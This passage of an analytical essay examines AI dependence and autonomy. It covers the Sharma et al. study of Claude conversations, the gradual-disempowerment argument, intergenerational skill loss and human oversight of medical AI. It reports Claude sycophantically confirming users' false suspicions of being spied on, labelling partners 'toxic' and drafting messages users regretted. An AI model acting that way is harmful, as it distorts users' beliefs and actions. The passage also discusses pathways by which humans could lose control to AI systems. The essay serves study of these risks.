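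Sharma and colleagues note that doctors have power over patients because they control prescriptions and much of what patients learn about their illness. The medical profession has responded by training doctors in ethics and making respect for patients' choices a central principle. A chatbot can have similar influence over what someone believes about her illness, but no professional body can bar it from practice for abusing that influence.

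The third case is a blind woman who uses an AI app to read her post, menus and medicine labels. The first premise may be true of her, since her braille may get slower. The second is plausible too, because it is hard to manage one's affairs without reading. Yet the conclusion is false, because she can now read her bank letters in private whenever she likes, where she used to ask a neighbour to read them aloud. The argument omits the possibility that a system adds more to a person's autonomy than it removes. She does depend on a company that could raise the price or drop the app, and she may not notice when it misreads a letter. She would be sensible to keep a second app and stay on good terms with the neighbour, but giving up the app would leave her with fewer choices.

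The last case is a man who sends his girlfriend AI-written messages word for word. Sharma and colleagues found conversations like this that ran to more than 100 exchanges, with the AI supplying the wording, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. The second premise is strongest in this case, because deciding what to tell a partner is partly how people work out what they feel. The first premise is less certain, because nobody has tested whether people who do this get worse at writing such messages themselves, although the experiments on arithmetic and reading make it likely.

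A single message can also misrepresent him even when his ability to write is intact. The erosion argument doesn't cover this loss because it concerns only capacities. But people have long sent greeting cards with printed verses, and a man who struggles for words may find that the AI's draft says exactly what he meant. It matters more whether he would have noticed and changed the message if it had said something he didn't mean.

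In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues expect chatbots to threaten important capacities more often than writing or calculators did, partly because AI can also take over judgment. Companies also often design AI products to keep people using them, and, unlike books and calculators, many assistants adapt to the user. But people may use AI mostly for tasks that don't replace their judgment. About 40% of the conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study were about software development, where most decisions have little to do with the user's deeper values.

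### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues set out to measure what happens to people in a conversation rather than which abilities they keep. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. The Decoder, a news site about AI, illustrates all three with the example of someone who asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, it may distort the person's view of the facts. If it tells them to put self-protection before communication, it may displace their priorities. If they then send a confrontational message that Claude drafted, they may have done something they would not otherwise have done.

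The first part of this definition covers more than autonomy. Someone who has the wrong time for a train holds a false belief, but she still governs her own life. False beliefs threaten autonomy when they concern something that guides how a person lives, such as whether her husband loves her. The other two parts are close to what Frankfurt and Dworkin meant by autonomy.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could disempower the user. In their terms, every doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because of her position, but she actually does so only if she acts against what the patient considers his own interests. They looked for signs of actual disempowerment in the conversation, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

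The study covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,000 or so from "none" to "severe". In a check on 350 ratings, the larger model gave the same rating as a person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The rates of severe potential below come from Anthropic's post about the study, and the rates of actual harm come from the study itself.

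| What is distorted | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the middle one because the researchers also looked for harm in conversations with moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each form.

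All the severe rates are below one in a thousand, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude, and someone who holds a false belief doesn't know it is false. The absence of observed cases of distorted value judgments is especially weak evidence that they don't happen, since people may take years to notice that they have adopted someone else's values.

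Two of the study's four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, and they used the company's models to study its product. They published results that are unflattering to Anthropic, along with the instructions they gave the models, so other companies could repeat the study on their own chatbots. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations, which are private.

### Where the risk is highest

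The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health and about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, where a programmer who accepts Claude's code has usually not handed over a decision about how to live. This fits the idea that the erosion argument's second premise holds for some capacities but not others.

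In conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already suspected more often than it made things up, which was rare. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person thought or felt. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it. In some of the severe cases, Claude agreed that family members or intelligence services were spying on the user and treated technical glitches as evidence. Some users then ended relationships or sent hostile messages, and most of those who had adopted such beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation.

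Other users asked Claude to judge people. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, often without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". On Frankfurt's account, we would expect this reaction from someone who has acted on a motive that was not their own.

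Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued for months, so the release alone can't explain it. People also talked to Claude more about personal matters, but the share rose within those topics too.

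Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the mix of rated conversations may have changed. A model that makes fewer obvious mistakes gets fewer complaints about them, so conversations about personal troubles make up a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, so it would be rash to conclude that Claude was becoming more harmful or its users more dependent.

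### Why people rate these conversations highly

Users approved of about 80% of the conversations they rated. The approval rate was even higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in all three forms. This could mean that people freely choose to defer to an AI, or that liking to defer is itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

An example from the study supports the first reading. In one of the test conversations the researchers generated, a user has a report due at five, has not eaten by one o'clock, and asks the AI to decide what to do. In one answer, the AI tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. In another, it gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The researchers' grading model classed the first answer as disempowering, but a preference model, which companies use in training to predict which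 answers people will like, scored it higher than the second.

Most hungry people would probably prefer the answer that the preference model favored, and it is hard to say which of the user's values the first answer overrode. Sharma and colleagues accept that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently because of such polite additions. They also hold that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. If many highly rated conversations were like this one, the ratings mainly show that people like a clear answer when they ask for one.

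Another possible explanation is that users approve of harmful conversations until they notice the harm. They gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently taken on false beliefs, and well below-average ratings to those in which they had acted against their values. The high ratings are the better evidence for this explanation, since someone who believes a false story has no reason to mark it down. The low ratings add little, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs that a user had acted against their values.

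Margondai and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, which they call *preference inversion*. A person is in this state if she prefers to leave a task to AI, can no longer do it well enough alone, and denies or plays down the loss. If she could still do the task, or knows what she has given up, they regard her preference as rational delegation. A high rating is evidence only that she prefers to leave the task to AI. Their paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how common the state is.

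The third condition could be abused by critics who treat any satisfied user as someone in denial. Researchers could make it fairer by asking people to predict how well they would do without the AI and then having them try. Someone who predicts correctly and still prefers the AI has made an informed choice, while someone who wrongly expects to manage has approved of an arrangement she doesn't understand. The test has to concern a capacity that matters to how a person lives, because a driver who overestimates her map-reading would meet all three conditions without being any less autonomous.

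A simpler problem is that users rated conversations with Claude before they could see most of the consequences. If a man sent his girlfriend a message, his opinion of it a month later, when he knows how she took it, would be much better evidence of what he wants on reflection.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Describing one's own dependence is closer to reflection than clicking a button is. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey, conducted in the summer of 2025, of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter (74) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. They typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. Session length did not distinguish the two groups.

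Their written answers describe turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, often to save time, and relying on it to learn, make decisions and deal with feelings for them. One felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. Another had used one to get through a mathematics class. A programmer who now spent more time reviewing code than writing it felt that their ability to write it was fading. Some also reported better grades, and one said that a chatbot's feedback had made them more sociable.

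Several respondents had lost confidence as well. One sometimes felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things alone. Another had begun to wonder whether their skills were really their own. If Mackenzie is right about self-trust, such people may have become less autonomous even with their abilities unchanged, because people who don't trust their own judgment are unlikely to act on it.

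The same 74 people mostly disagreed with the statements on existing questionnaires about AI dependence. They typically chose the strongest disagreement available when asked whether they could not bear to lose access to chatbots. Milton and colleagues conclude that these questionnaires, many of which draw on research into addiction, miss what dependence on AI is like. Another possibility is that many respondents could do without chatbots fairly easily and call themselves dependent because they feel uneasy about how often they use them.

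That unease matters for interpreting the high ratings in the Claude study, because a person can like each answer she gets and still wish she asked for fewer. The respondents who called themselves dependent were more enthusiastic about AI than the others and agreed more strongly that they used it to improve their abilities. Yet one admitted turning to chatbots too quickly, knowing it would probably be better to do the work alone. This is a mild version of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

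Milton and colleagues conclude that people's autonomy declines when they use chatbots in this way, but their evidence shows only that some people feel it declining. Their questionnaire did not measure skills, and they did not follow anyone over time. They recruited some participants through a newsletter for Microsoft interns, so the sample may not resemble young Americans in general. Microsoft also sells chatbots and employs three of the six authors.

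The Claude study found more extreme dependence. In some conversations, users asked whether to shower or eat first, or said that their brain could not "hold structure alone". Among people with moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter seemed to have nobody else to turn to. Greater reliance was also associated with greater disempowerment potential. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, and people in a crisis may both rely on Claude more and be easier to mislead. Someone who asks whether to shower or eat first may be losing control of her life, or she may have an attention disorder and the AI's prompts could help her much as the reading app helps the blind woman.

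### A criterion and its hardest case

One way to tell these two people apart is to ask whether each can still judge if the AI serves their own values, and reject its help when it doesn't. Dependence reduces a person's autonomy to the extent that it weakens either ability, and nothing else makes up for that loss. The woman with the attention disorder keeps her autonomy if she can tell that a suggested routine leaves no time for her children, and changes it. She would lose some autonomy if she followed the routine anyway because she no longer trusted her own view of what mattered.

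With a user's consent, researchers could test this by occasionally inserting a sentence into his draft that he doesn't mean and checking whether he sends it. In the Claude study's conversations with moderate or severe potential, users rarely objected to Claude's moral verdicts and objected somewhat more often to its scripts and plans. This is weaker evidence than a planted error would provide, because a person who never objects may simply be getting what he wants.

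The hardest case for the criterion is someone who chooses to lose the ability to make her own decisions. Imagine a woman so indecisive that she spends an hour deciding whether to answer a friend's invitation and misses the party. She knows she cares about her friends and her work. At 30, after thinking about it for a year and discussing it with her sister, she hands all her decisions to an AI. Ten years later, she has the friends and the job she wanted. She can no longer decide anything by herself, freely admits it, and would make the same choice again.

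Nobody manipulated her, and she knows what she has lost, so Margondai and colleagues could not call this preference inversion. Dworkin's point about the monastery seems to apply to her too. Yet the criterion implies that her dependence has made her less autonomous, because she could no longer tell whether the AI was still pursuing what she cares about.

One can reply that a person who freely gives up autonomy still loses it, just as money is gone even if its owner spent it freely. A monk under a vow of obedience can usually still recognise a corrupt abbot, but the woman has lost the ability to recognise a comparable fault in the AI. This reply is right about what she lost, but it overlooks how little autonomy she had at 30, when she could judge what mattered to her but could hardly ever act on it. The AI may have given her more of a life of her own, and there is no agreed way to weigh that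 gain against the loss.

The case would be easier if her sister went through the AI's decisions with her every few months and asked whether they still fit what she cares about. On a relational view, that help would be part of her autonomy. Without it, her life would match her values only as long as the company didn't change the AI, and she would probably be the last to notice if it did.

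## Dependence that passes from one generation to the next

A society can come to depend on AI even if none of its members loses a skill. People who learned to work without AI may keep that ability until they retire, while their replacements never acquire it. After a few decades, there may be nobody left who can do the work unaided.

### How a profession can lose a skill that no member loses

Suppose that careers in a profession last 40 years, that the same number of people retire every year, and that an equal number of beginners replace them. From year 0, beginners stop learning to work without AI, while everyone already in the profession keeps the skill until retirement. After t years, for t up to 40, the share who can work unaided is

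1 − t/40

Half the profession can do so after 20 years, and nobody after 40.

If the profession reverses the decision in year 20 and trains all its beginners fully again, the share of its members with the skill stays at a half for another 20 years. Everyone who retires in that time has the skill, so the newly trained beginners only replace them. The share starts to rise in year 40, when the people who never learned the skill begin to retire.

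| Year | Able to work unaided if full training never resumes | If it resumes in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 25% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 0% | 75% |
| 60 | 0% | 100% |

These figures assume that nobody learns the skill in mid-career. Courses for people already at work would speed up the recovery if someone could still teach them, but by year 40 all the possible teachers will have retired.

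Something similar happened to the American makers of Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, nobody knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency did make Fogbank again, after delays and at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The skill had been lost because those who had it left without training successors, not because anyone had become worse at the job.

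This differs from the ordinary division of labour. Most of us can't make antibiotics and depend on people who can, but those people exist and can teach others.

Beginners may stop learning even if everyone in the profession would regret it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an economy in which each person works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. A novice who works beside an expert picks up knowledge that the expert can't fully put into words, and starts the next period as skilled as that expert. Novices in effect exchange their labour for this training. If AI lets experts do more alone, they need that labour less and have less reason to take on novices. A firm that trained them anyway would bear the cost, while much of the benefit might go to whoever employed them later.

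The model describes what could happen, and nobody has yet followed a profession through a complete change of staff since chatbots appeared. Short-term experiments show that people learn less when AI does the work for them. Employers might notice the problem by year 5 and pay for training. Or the AI might become so reliable that the profession hardly needs the skill, just as most sailors hardly need to navigate by the stars.

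### Butler, Forster and Wiener

Long before computers existed, writers feared that people would become subordinate to machines. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a local newspaper titled *Darwin among the Machines*. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals ever had, because people kept improving them, and that more and more people were spending their lives tending machines. Butler expected humans to end up as something like the machines' domestic animals, probably well treated. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, the harm was already done.

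In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people become dependent through specialisation and habit. They live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. Each attendant gets to know his own part of the Machine better, but nobody understands the whole. When it starts to break down, people complain about the faults and then get used to them. By the time it stops, they cannot repair it or live without it.

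The mathematician Norbert Wiener was more concerned with speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine may act so fast that people find out what it is doing too late to stop it. He argued that they should therefore make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

These works suggest different things to look for, though none is evidence that people will become subordinate to machines. Forster's mechanism requires a long time and a loss of understanding. Wiener's could operate within minutes, even among people who have all their skills. Butler's can operate without ignorance or haste, because each improvement may be sensible for the person who makes it.

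### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives Butler's worry a modern form. It argues that people could keep all their skills and still lose influence, because society would no longer need them. Economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and protest, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. AI could remove that need for human work and thought, and people's votes and purchases would then count for less too.

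Most people live on wages, and firms make what people with money want to buy. If AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply, firms that insist on human workers lose customers to firms that don't. When earlier machines destroyed jobs, people moved to new ones, but a sufficiently general AI could take the new jobs as well. Wages would then make up a smaller share of income, and ordinary people's purchases would have less effect on what firms produce. Human managers are also slower than AI, so firms have reason to let AI decide where to invest. At first people might simply have a smaller share of a much larger economy. Later, when they have to compete with AI-run firms for land and energy, some might be unable to afford necessities.

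Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A custom that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out, because they have fewer children, pupils and admirers. AI systems can write, recommend and discuss ideas without people, so harmful ideas could spread without this check. People might also fail to notice. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. Someone whose tastes have shifted wants different things and doesn't feel a loss.

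Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives even a selfish ruler some reason to keep them healthy and educated, and lets them resist by striking or refusing orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the police and office work, a government could neglect its citizens with few consequences for itself. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines such a situation around 2049. Governments focus on visible emergencies while people's economic role slowly shrinks. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve algorithmic recommendations whose reasoning few people can follow.

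A healthy society can often use one of these systems to correct another. Suppose AI leaves many people without wages, and they want the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone a pension. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections could all weaken at once. The companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying. The government depends on their taxes and may fear that they will move abroad. People without jobs can't strike. Much of what they read about the proposed tax comes from AI, and some of it may persuade them that resisting AI is backward. No single obstacle is decisive, but each makes the others harder to overcome. People might eventually be unable to regain influence over any of these systems, and possibly unable to secure their own survival.

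People may also lose influence before AI can replace them. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete first with teams of people and AI. If those teams produce more, but the people in them replace their own judgment with the AI's, economic and cultural work could drift away from human values even while humans still do it in name.

Parts of this argument rest on evidence. Most people depend on wages, and governments that need their citizens' taxes have reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from resources such as oil and so need less from their citizens. But the evidence on these states is disputed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make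 them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one.

The claims that AI will replace nearly all human work and that people will then be unable to regain their influence are extrapolations. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position* (2025), a type of paper that argues for a view and need not report new findings.

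### Objections to the argument

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes a related argument, in which people hand most decisions to AI because it decides better than they do, and so lose control of the future. The main objection it lists is that people already own software that far outperforms them and have not lost control of their lives to it. A route planner makes hundreds of small decisions on a trip, but the driver still ends up where she wanted to go.

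The objection works well when software carries out a goal its user has chosen and she can see whether it succeeded, but less well when the software chooses among goals or its results take decades to judge. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trustworthy adult to advise him. He owns the company but can't tell honest applicants from those who are only good at interviews. Whether people would be in his position depends largely on how well they can test AI systems, which the comparison doesn't settle.

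*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes published online, raises a different objection. Even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies, land and machines, so the income will go to people. AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. If people have the money, they will also decide which culture sells. People harmed by AI content will visibly do badly, and others will avoid copying them.

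One reply is that ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax office collects money in the King's name, but he has no say in how much anyone pays. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on investments has no wages to fall back on if the state stops enforcing it. One weakness of the royal example is that English kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against one and replaced another, so the history suggests that people with power tend to defend it.

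The ownership objection also applies only to people who own assets. Many people own little, and the notes' author accepts that without wages they could lose most of their influence. The author guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do as people intend, is about ten times less likely than a few people holding extreme power or AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. The reasoning is plausible, because a handful of leaders would have strong reasons to protect themselves and would need only a few people to agree. Everyone else would still be dominated, because they would live at the mercy of those leaders.

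AI systems might also defend human interests. If they reliably did what people wanted, leaders could ask a truthful AI adviser whether their policies would eventually lead them to lose power, and each voter could have an AI to represent them. According to the notes, refusing to hand decisions to such systems could even be a serious mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Much depends on whose wishes the system follows. An AI that faithfully serves an advertising company will try to sell advertising, and one that serves a ministry may protect the ministry against both voters and the minister. Giving everyone a personal AI would help balance this, but people might not choose truthful ones. The notes describe such a case as the best version of the argument for gradual disempowerment, in which people get used to letting AI systems pursue worthless goals, come to resent warnings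 about it, and buy systems that play the danger down. This could happen without a hostile AI, but only if most people ignored the warnings for a long time.

If the process is gradual, people should have time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of this kind include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the process. People interpret what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines two decades later, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, because the European Union, the United States and China have very different laws and institutions.

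He is right that people are unlikely to become powerless everywhere at once without resisting. But people can resist and lose, as the machine-breakers did. Kulveit and colleagues' point about strikes also applies to the screenwriters, who had bargaining power only as long as the studios needed them. The differences between countries may be the stronger reason for hope, because if one country keeps human doctors in practice, others can later learn from them.

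A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions the assumption by Kulveit and colleagues that today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own failures. If institutions already do this badly, society has less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but also weaker means of stopping the decline.

### A right to withdraw and the ability to use it

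A society's laws may give it a formal right to stop using an AI system even when it lacks the practical ability to stop without intolerable harm. Suppose that in year 30 of the illustration, a parliament orders hospitals to stop using AI to read scans. The law takes effect immediately, but only a quarter of radiologists can read a scan unaided. Even if hospitals employ as many radiologists as they did before AI, and those who can work unaided each read as many scans as radiologists did then, three quarters of the scans will go unread. Parliament would probably repeal the law within weeks.

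A practical skill can survive after an institution stops teaching it. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on celestial navigation in 1998, when satellites seemed to have made the skill unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015 because of fears that hackers could disrupt GPS. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it for their licences. The Navy also had time to retrain people because GPS was still working. A country whose only AI supplier failed overnight would have to find food, fuel and medical care during the months or years it took to train people.

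Competition can remove the ability to stop using AI too. A bank may have staff who can assess loans without AI, but if they take a week and its rivals take a minute, it will lose its customers. It could stop using AI only if the other banks did the same. Switching to another AI supplier is often easier, but the bank would still depend on AI, even if it no longer depended on a particular company.

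*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar distinction to decide when a loss of human influence is permanent. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. Delegating decisions to AI, however many, is not enough, because people may still have alternatives and institutions that can change the arrangement. This test is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because a society that never tries to do without a system may wrongly believe for decades that it could.

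### Whether later generations can be wronged

People can have a complaint about lacking a capacity they never had, at least when it matters for running their own lives. If nobody teaches a child to read, her parents and her school have wronged her, because she could have learned and will need to read. She would have no similar complaint about never learning to shoe a horse, because she can run her own life without that skill.

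The case is harder for someone born long after the decision. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large social choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if society had chosen differently. A woman born in year 150 of the illustration would probably never have been born if the profession had gone on training beginners, so she can't say that she would have been better off that way. If her life is worth living, it is hard to see how the decision harmed her.

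Parfit thought such choices make the outcome worse if the people who live have worse lives than other people would have had in their place, even when the choice is worse for nobody in particular. The philosopher Lukas Meyer argues instead that earlier people harm later ones if they cause them to live below a certain minimum standard, whether or not the later people would otherwise have existed. Neither view settles whether being unable to work or decide without AI makes a life worse or puts it below the minimum.

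Parfit's problem also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. A child born in year 10 already exists when the adults around her decide whether to teach her, and some of them still have the skill. If she needs it and they don't teach her, they wrong her just as the parents who don't teach their daughter to read wrong their daughter. The people who first adopted the AI may therefore be less responsible than each later group that could still have taught its children and didn't.

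### Whether contentment settles the matter

Later generations may be happy with their dependence. Their happiness would be some evidence that nothing has gone wrong, but only weak evidence if they have never known anything else. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described how people stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. *Memetic Capture* adds a reason to expect this with AI, since the culture that makes people dependent may also form their idea of a good life.

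On its own, that reasoning would discredit every generation's preferences, including those of people who now worry about AI, because every generation gets its preferences from its culture. Few of these people regret that they can't recite epic poems from memory, though an ancient Greek might have pitied them for it. A critic who dismisses later generations' contentment needs a reason to trust her own preferences more than theirs. A fairer test is whether later generations would stay content if they learned what people used to be able to do and had a real chance to learn it themselves. Contentment is much better evidence when people know about the old skill and decline to learn it than when they have never heard of it.

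In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that technology had given people power over the whole future of humanity, and that they must use it in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. For Jonas, this meant protecting later people's capacity to take responsibility as well as their happiness. On his view, a population that had handed all responsibility to machines would be a failure even if its members were informed and content. But it is hard to say what counts as "genuine". A list of essential human abilities written in 1863 would probably have included several that hardly anyone now misses.

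### Leaving later people able to choose again

Some later writers propose standards that depend less on one ideal of human life. The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss, in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), argued that each generation should conserve enough natural and cultural diversity that it does not unduly restrict the next generation's options. The political philosopher Brian Barry held that later people should have the opportunity to live well by their own conception of a good life.

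*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes two ways in which AI could close off such options. In enfeeblement, people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. In value lock-in, society fixes its present moral and political views before people have had time to improve them. Either could happen without the other. People might keep their skills but live under rules they can't change, or they might be free to change the rules but lack the skill to manage without AI.

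It is debatable whether leaving later people able to reconsider their dependence on AI is a separate duty or just part of leaving them well off. Imagine two societies in 2150 that are equally rich, healthy and content. The first has a few thousand people who can run hospitals without AI and teach others to do so, and the second has none. The first society is safer if the AI fails, which is a reason to prefer it even for someone who cares only about welfare. If the AI never fails, the difference matters only if being able to refuse it is valuable even when nobody does. Anyone who thinks that the slave of a kind master is unfree has a reason to value that ability, because the second society gets its medical care only as long as whoever controls the AI allows it.

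Such a duty can't require people to preserve every ability, because practising a skill that nobody uses takes years of someone's life, and that person's interests matter too. It makes more sense to keep the abilities from which people could rebuild others, such as reading technical records, teaching, and judging whether a system does what they want. This may require training only a few people. If one beginner in 20 in the illustration still learned to work unaided, the share with the skill would never fall below 5%. The profession couldn't give up AI quickly, but it would always have people who could teach the skill.

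## Ways to divide supervision between people and machines

A hospital could have people check everything its machines do, have machines check everything its people do, or choose one of many arrangements in between. Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 head scans a year, and 900 of them show bleeding in the brain. Software scores each scan for the probability of bleeding. It flags 2,000 scans and clears 18,000, including 36 that do show bleeding. Without the software, the hospital's radiologists would miss 45 of the 900. At present, the radiologist on duty sees the score as soon as she opens a scan, and then signs a report.

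### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* holds that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what happens. The radiologist lacks it if emergency doctors act on the score before her report arrives. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and decide how to respond. The radiologist might need to know that the software does badly on patients who have just had brain surgery.

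The third condition is self-control, which means the supervisor can choose an action and carry it out. She can't do this if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The fourth is having intentions that fit the role. A radiologist who has to finish 100 reports per shift may care more about finishing than about finding the software's mistakes.

According to the paper, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for what she does. If so, a hospital that denies a radiologist any of these can't fairly blame her for a missed bleed. The conditions come from argument rather than experiment, but they help in comparing remedies, since most remedies improve only one or two of them.

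### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The hospital could hide the score until the radiologist has recorded her own finding. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it. The hospital can also use the record to check how often she changed her mind and whether she was right to.

The benefit depends on how independent her mistakes are from the software's. If they are fully independent, only about two bleeds a year will be missed by both (5% of 4% of 900). If she always goes along with the score, she will miss all 36 that the software misses. The true figure is probably in between, because some bleeds are hard for anyone to see. She also has to handle disagreements with the software well, perhaps by asking a second radiologist.

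Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this kind of design in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 people. Designs that made people think before using the AI's advice, including one in which they decided first, reduced over-reliance more than showing the advice with an explanation. None of the designs eliminated over-reliance, and participants rated the ones that reduced it most the worst. The questions were about nutrition, so radiologists might respond differently.

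Having the radiologist judge first saves the hospital no labour, because someone still has to read every scan in full. A radiologist in a hurry could also type "normal" each time just to reveal the score. The arrangement conflicts with a main use of such software, which is moving urgent scans to the front of the queue, because the radiologist can infer from a scan's early placement what the software found. The hospital could disguise this by moving some ordinary scans forward too, but then patients with bleeding would wait longer.

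### Regular practice without AI

Another option is to turn the software off one day in ten. The radiologists would then read about 2,000 scans a year unaided, including 90 with bleeding. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular unaided work so that an organisation keeps people who understand the task well enough to oversee it.

If the radiologists practiced on real patients without the software, they would miss four or five of those 90 bleeds, compared with between none and four if they judged first and then saw the score. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that they might do even worse on days without the software's help. The hospital could avoid most of the harm from these misses by having the software check each scan after the radiologist signs off and before the patient goes home. It could also have her practice on old scans with known outcomes. She would learn at once whether she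 was right, though she might try less hard when no patient is waiting.

Research on pilots suggests that people who rely on automation especially need to practise the thinking they would have to do without it. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

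Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that manual practice is incomplete unless it preserves three abilities: testing the AI's answer, reconstructing the reasoning behind it, and recognising cases that should go to someone else. On their view, a doctor does not need to be able to make every diagnosis without AI. A radiologist might benefit more from working out why the software wrongly cleared a scan than from reading another 50 easy ones. How much practice she would need is an open question.

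### Support for overseers

Practice and judging first are among the remedies in a list that Mitchell and colleagues published in August 2026. They wrote it for people who oversee AI agents, but much of it would suit a hospital. They ask developers to save the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it, group related actions so that she can judge them together, and sometimes ask her what evidence would change her mind. They ask employers to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, drop targets that reward speed, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Breaks would improve the radiologist's self-control, and dropping the target would improve her intentions.

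Some evidence suggests that the usual way of overseeing AI is unpleasant as well as unreliable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test but found this ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops examined how the work felt and what would help, so they don't show that doing so catches more errors.

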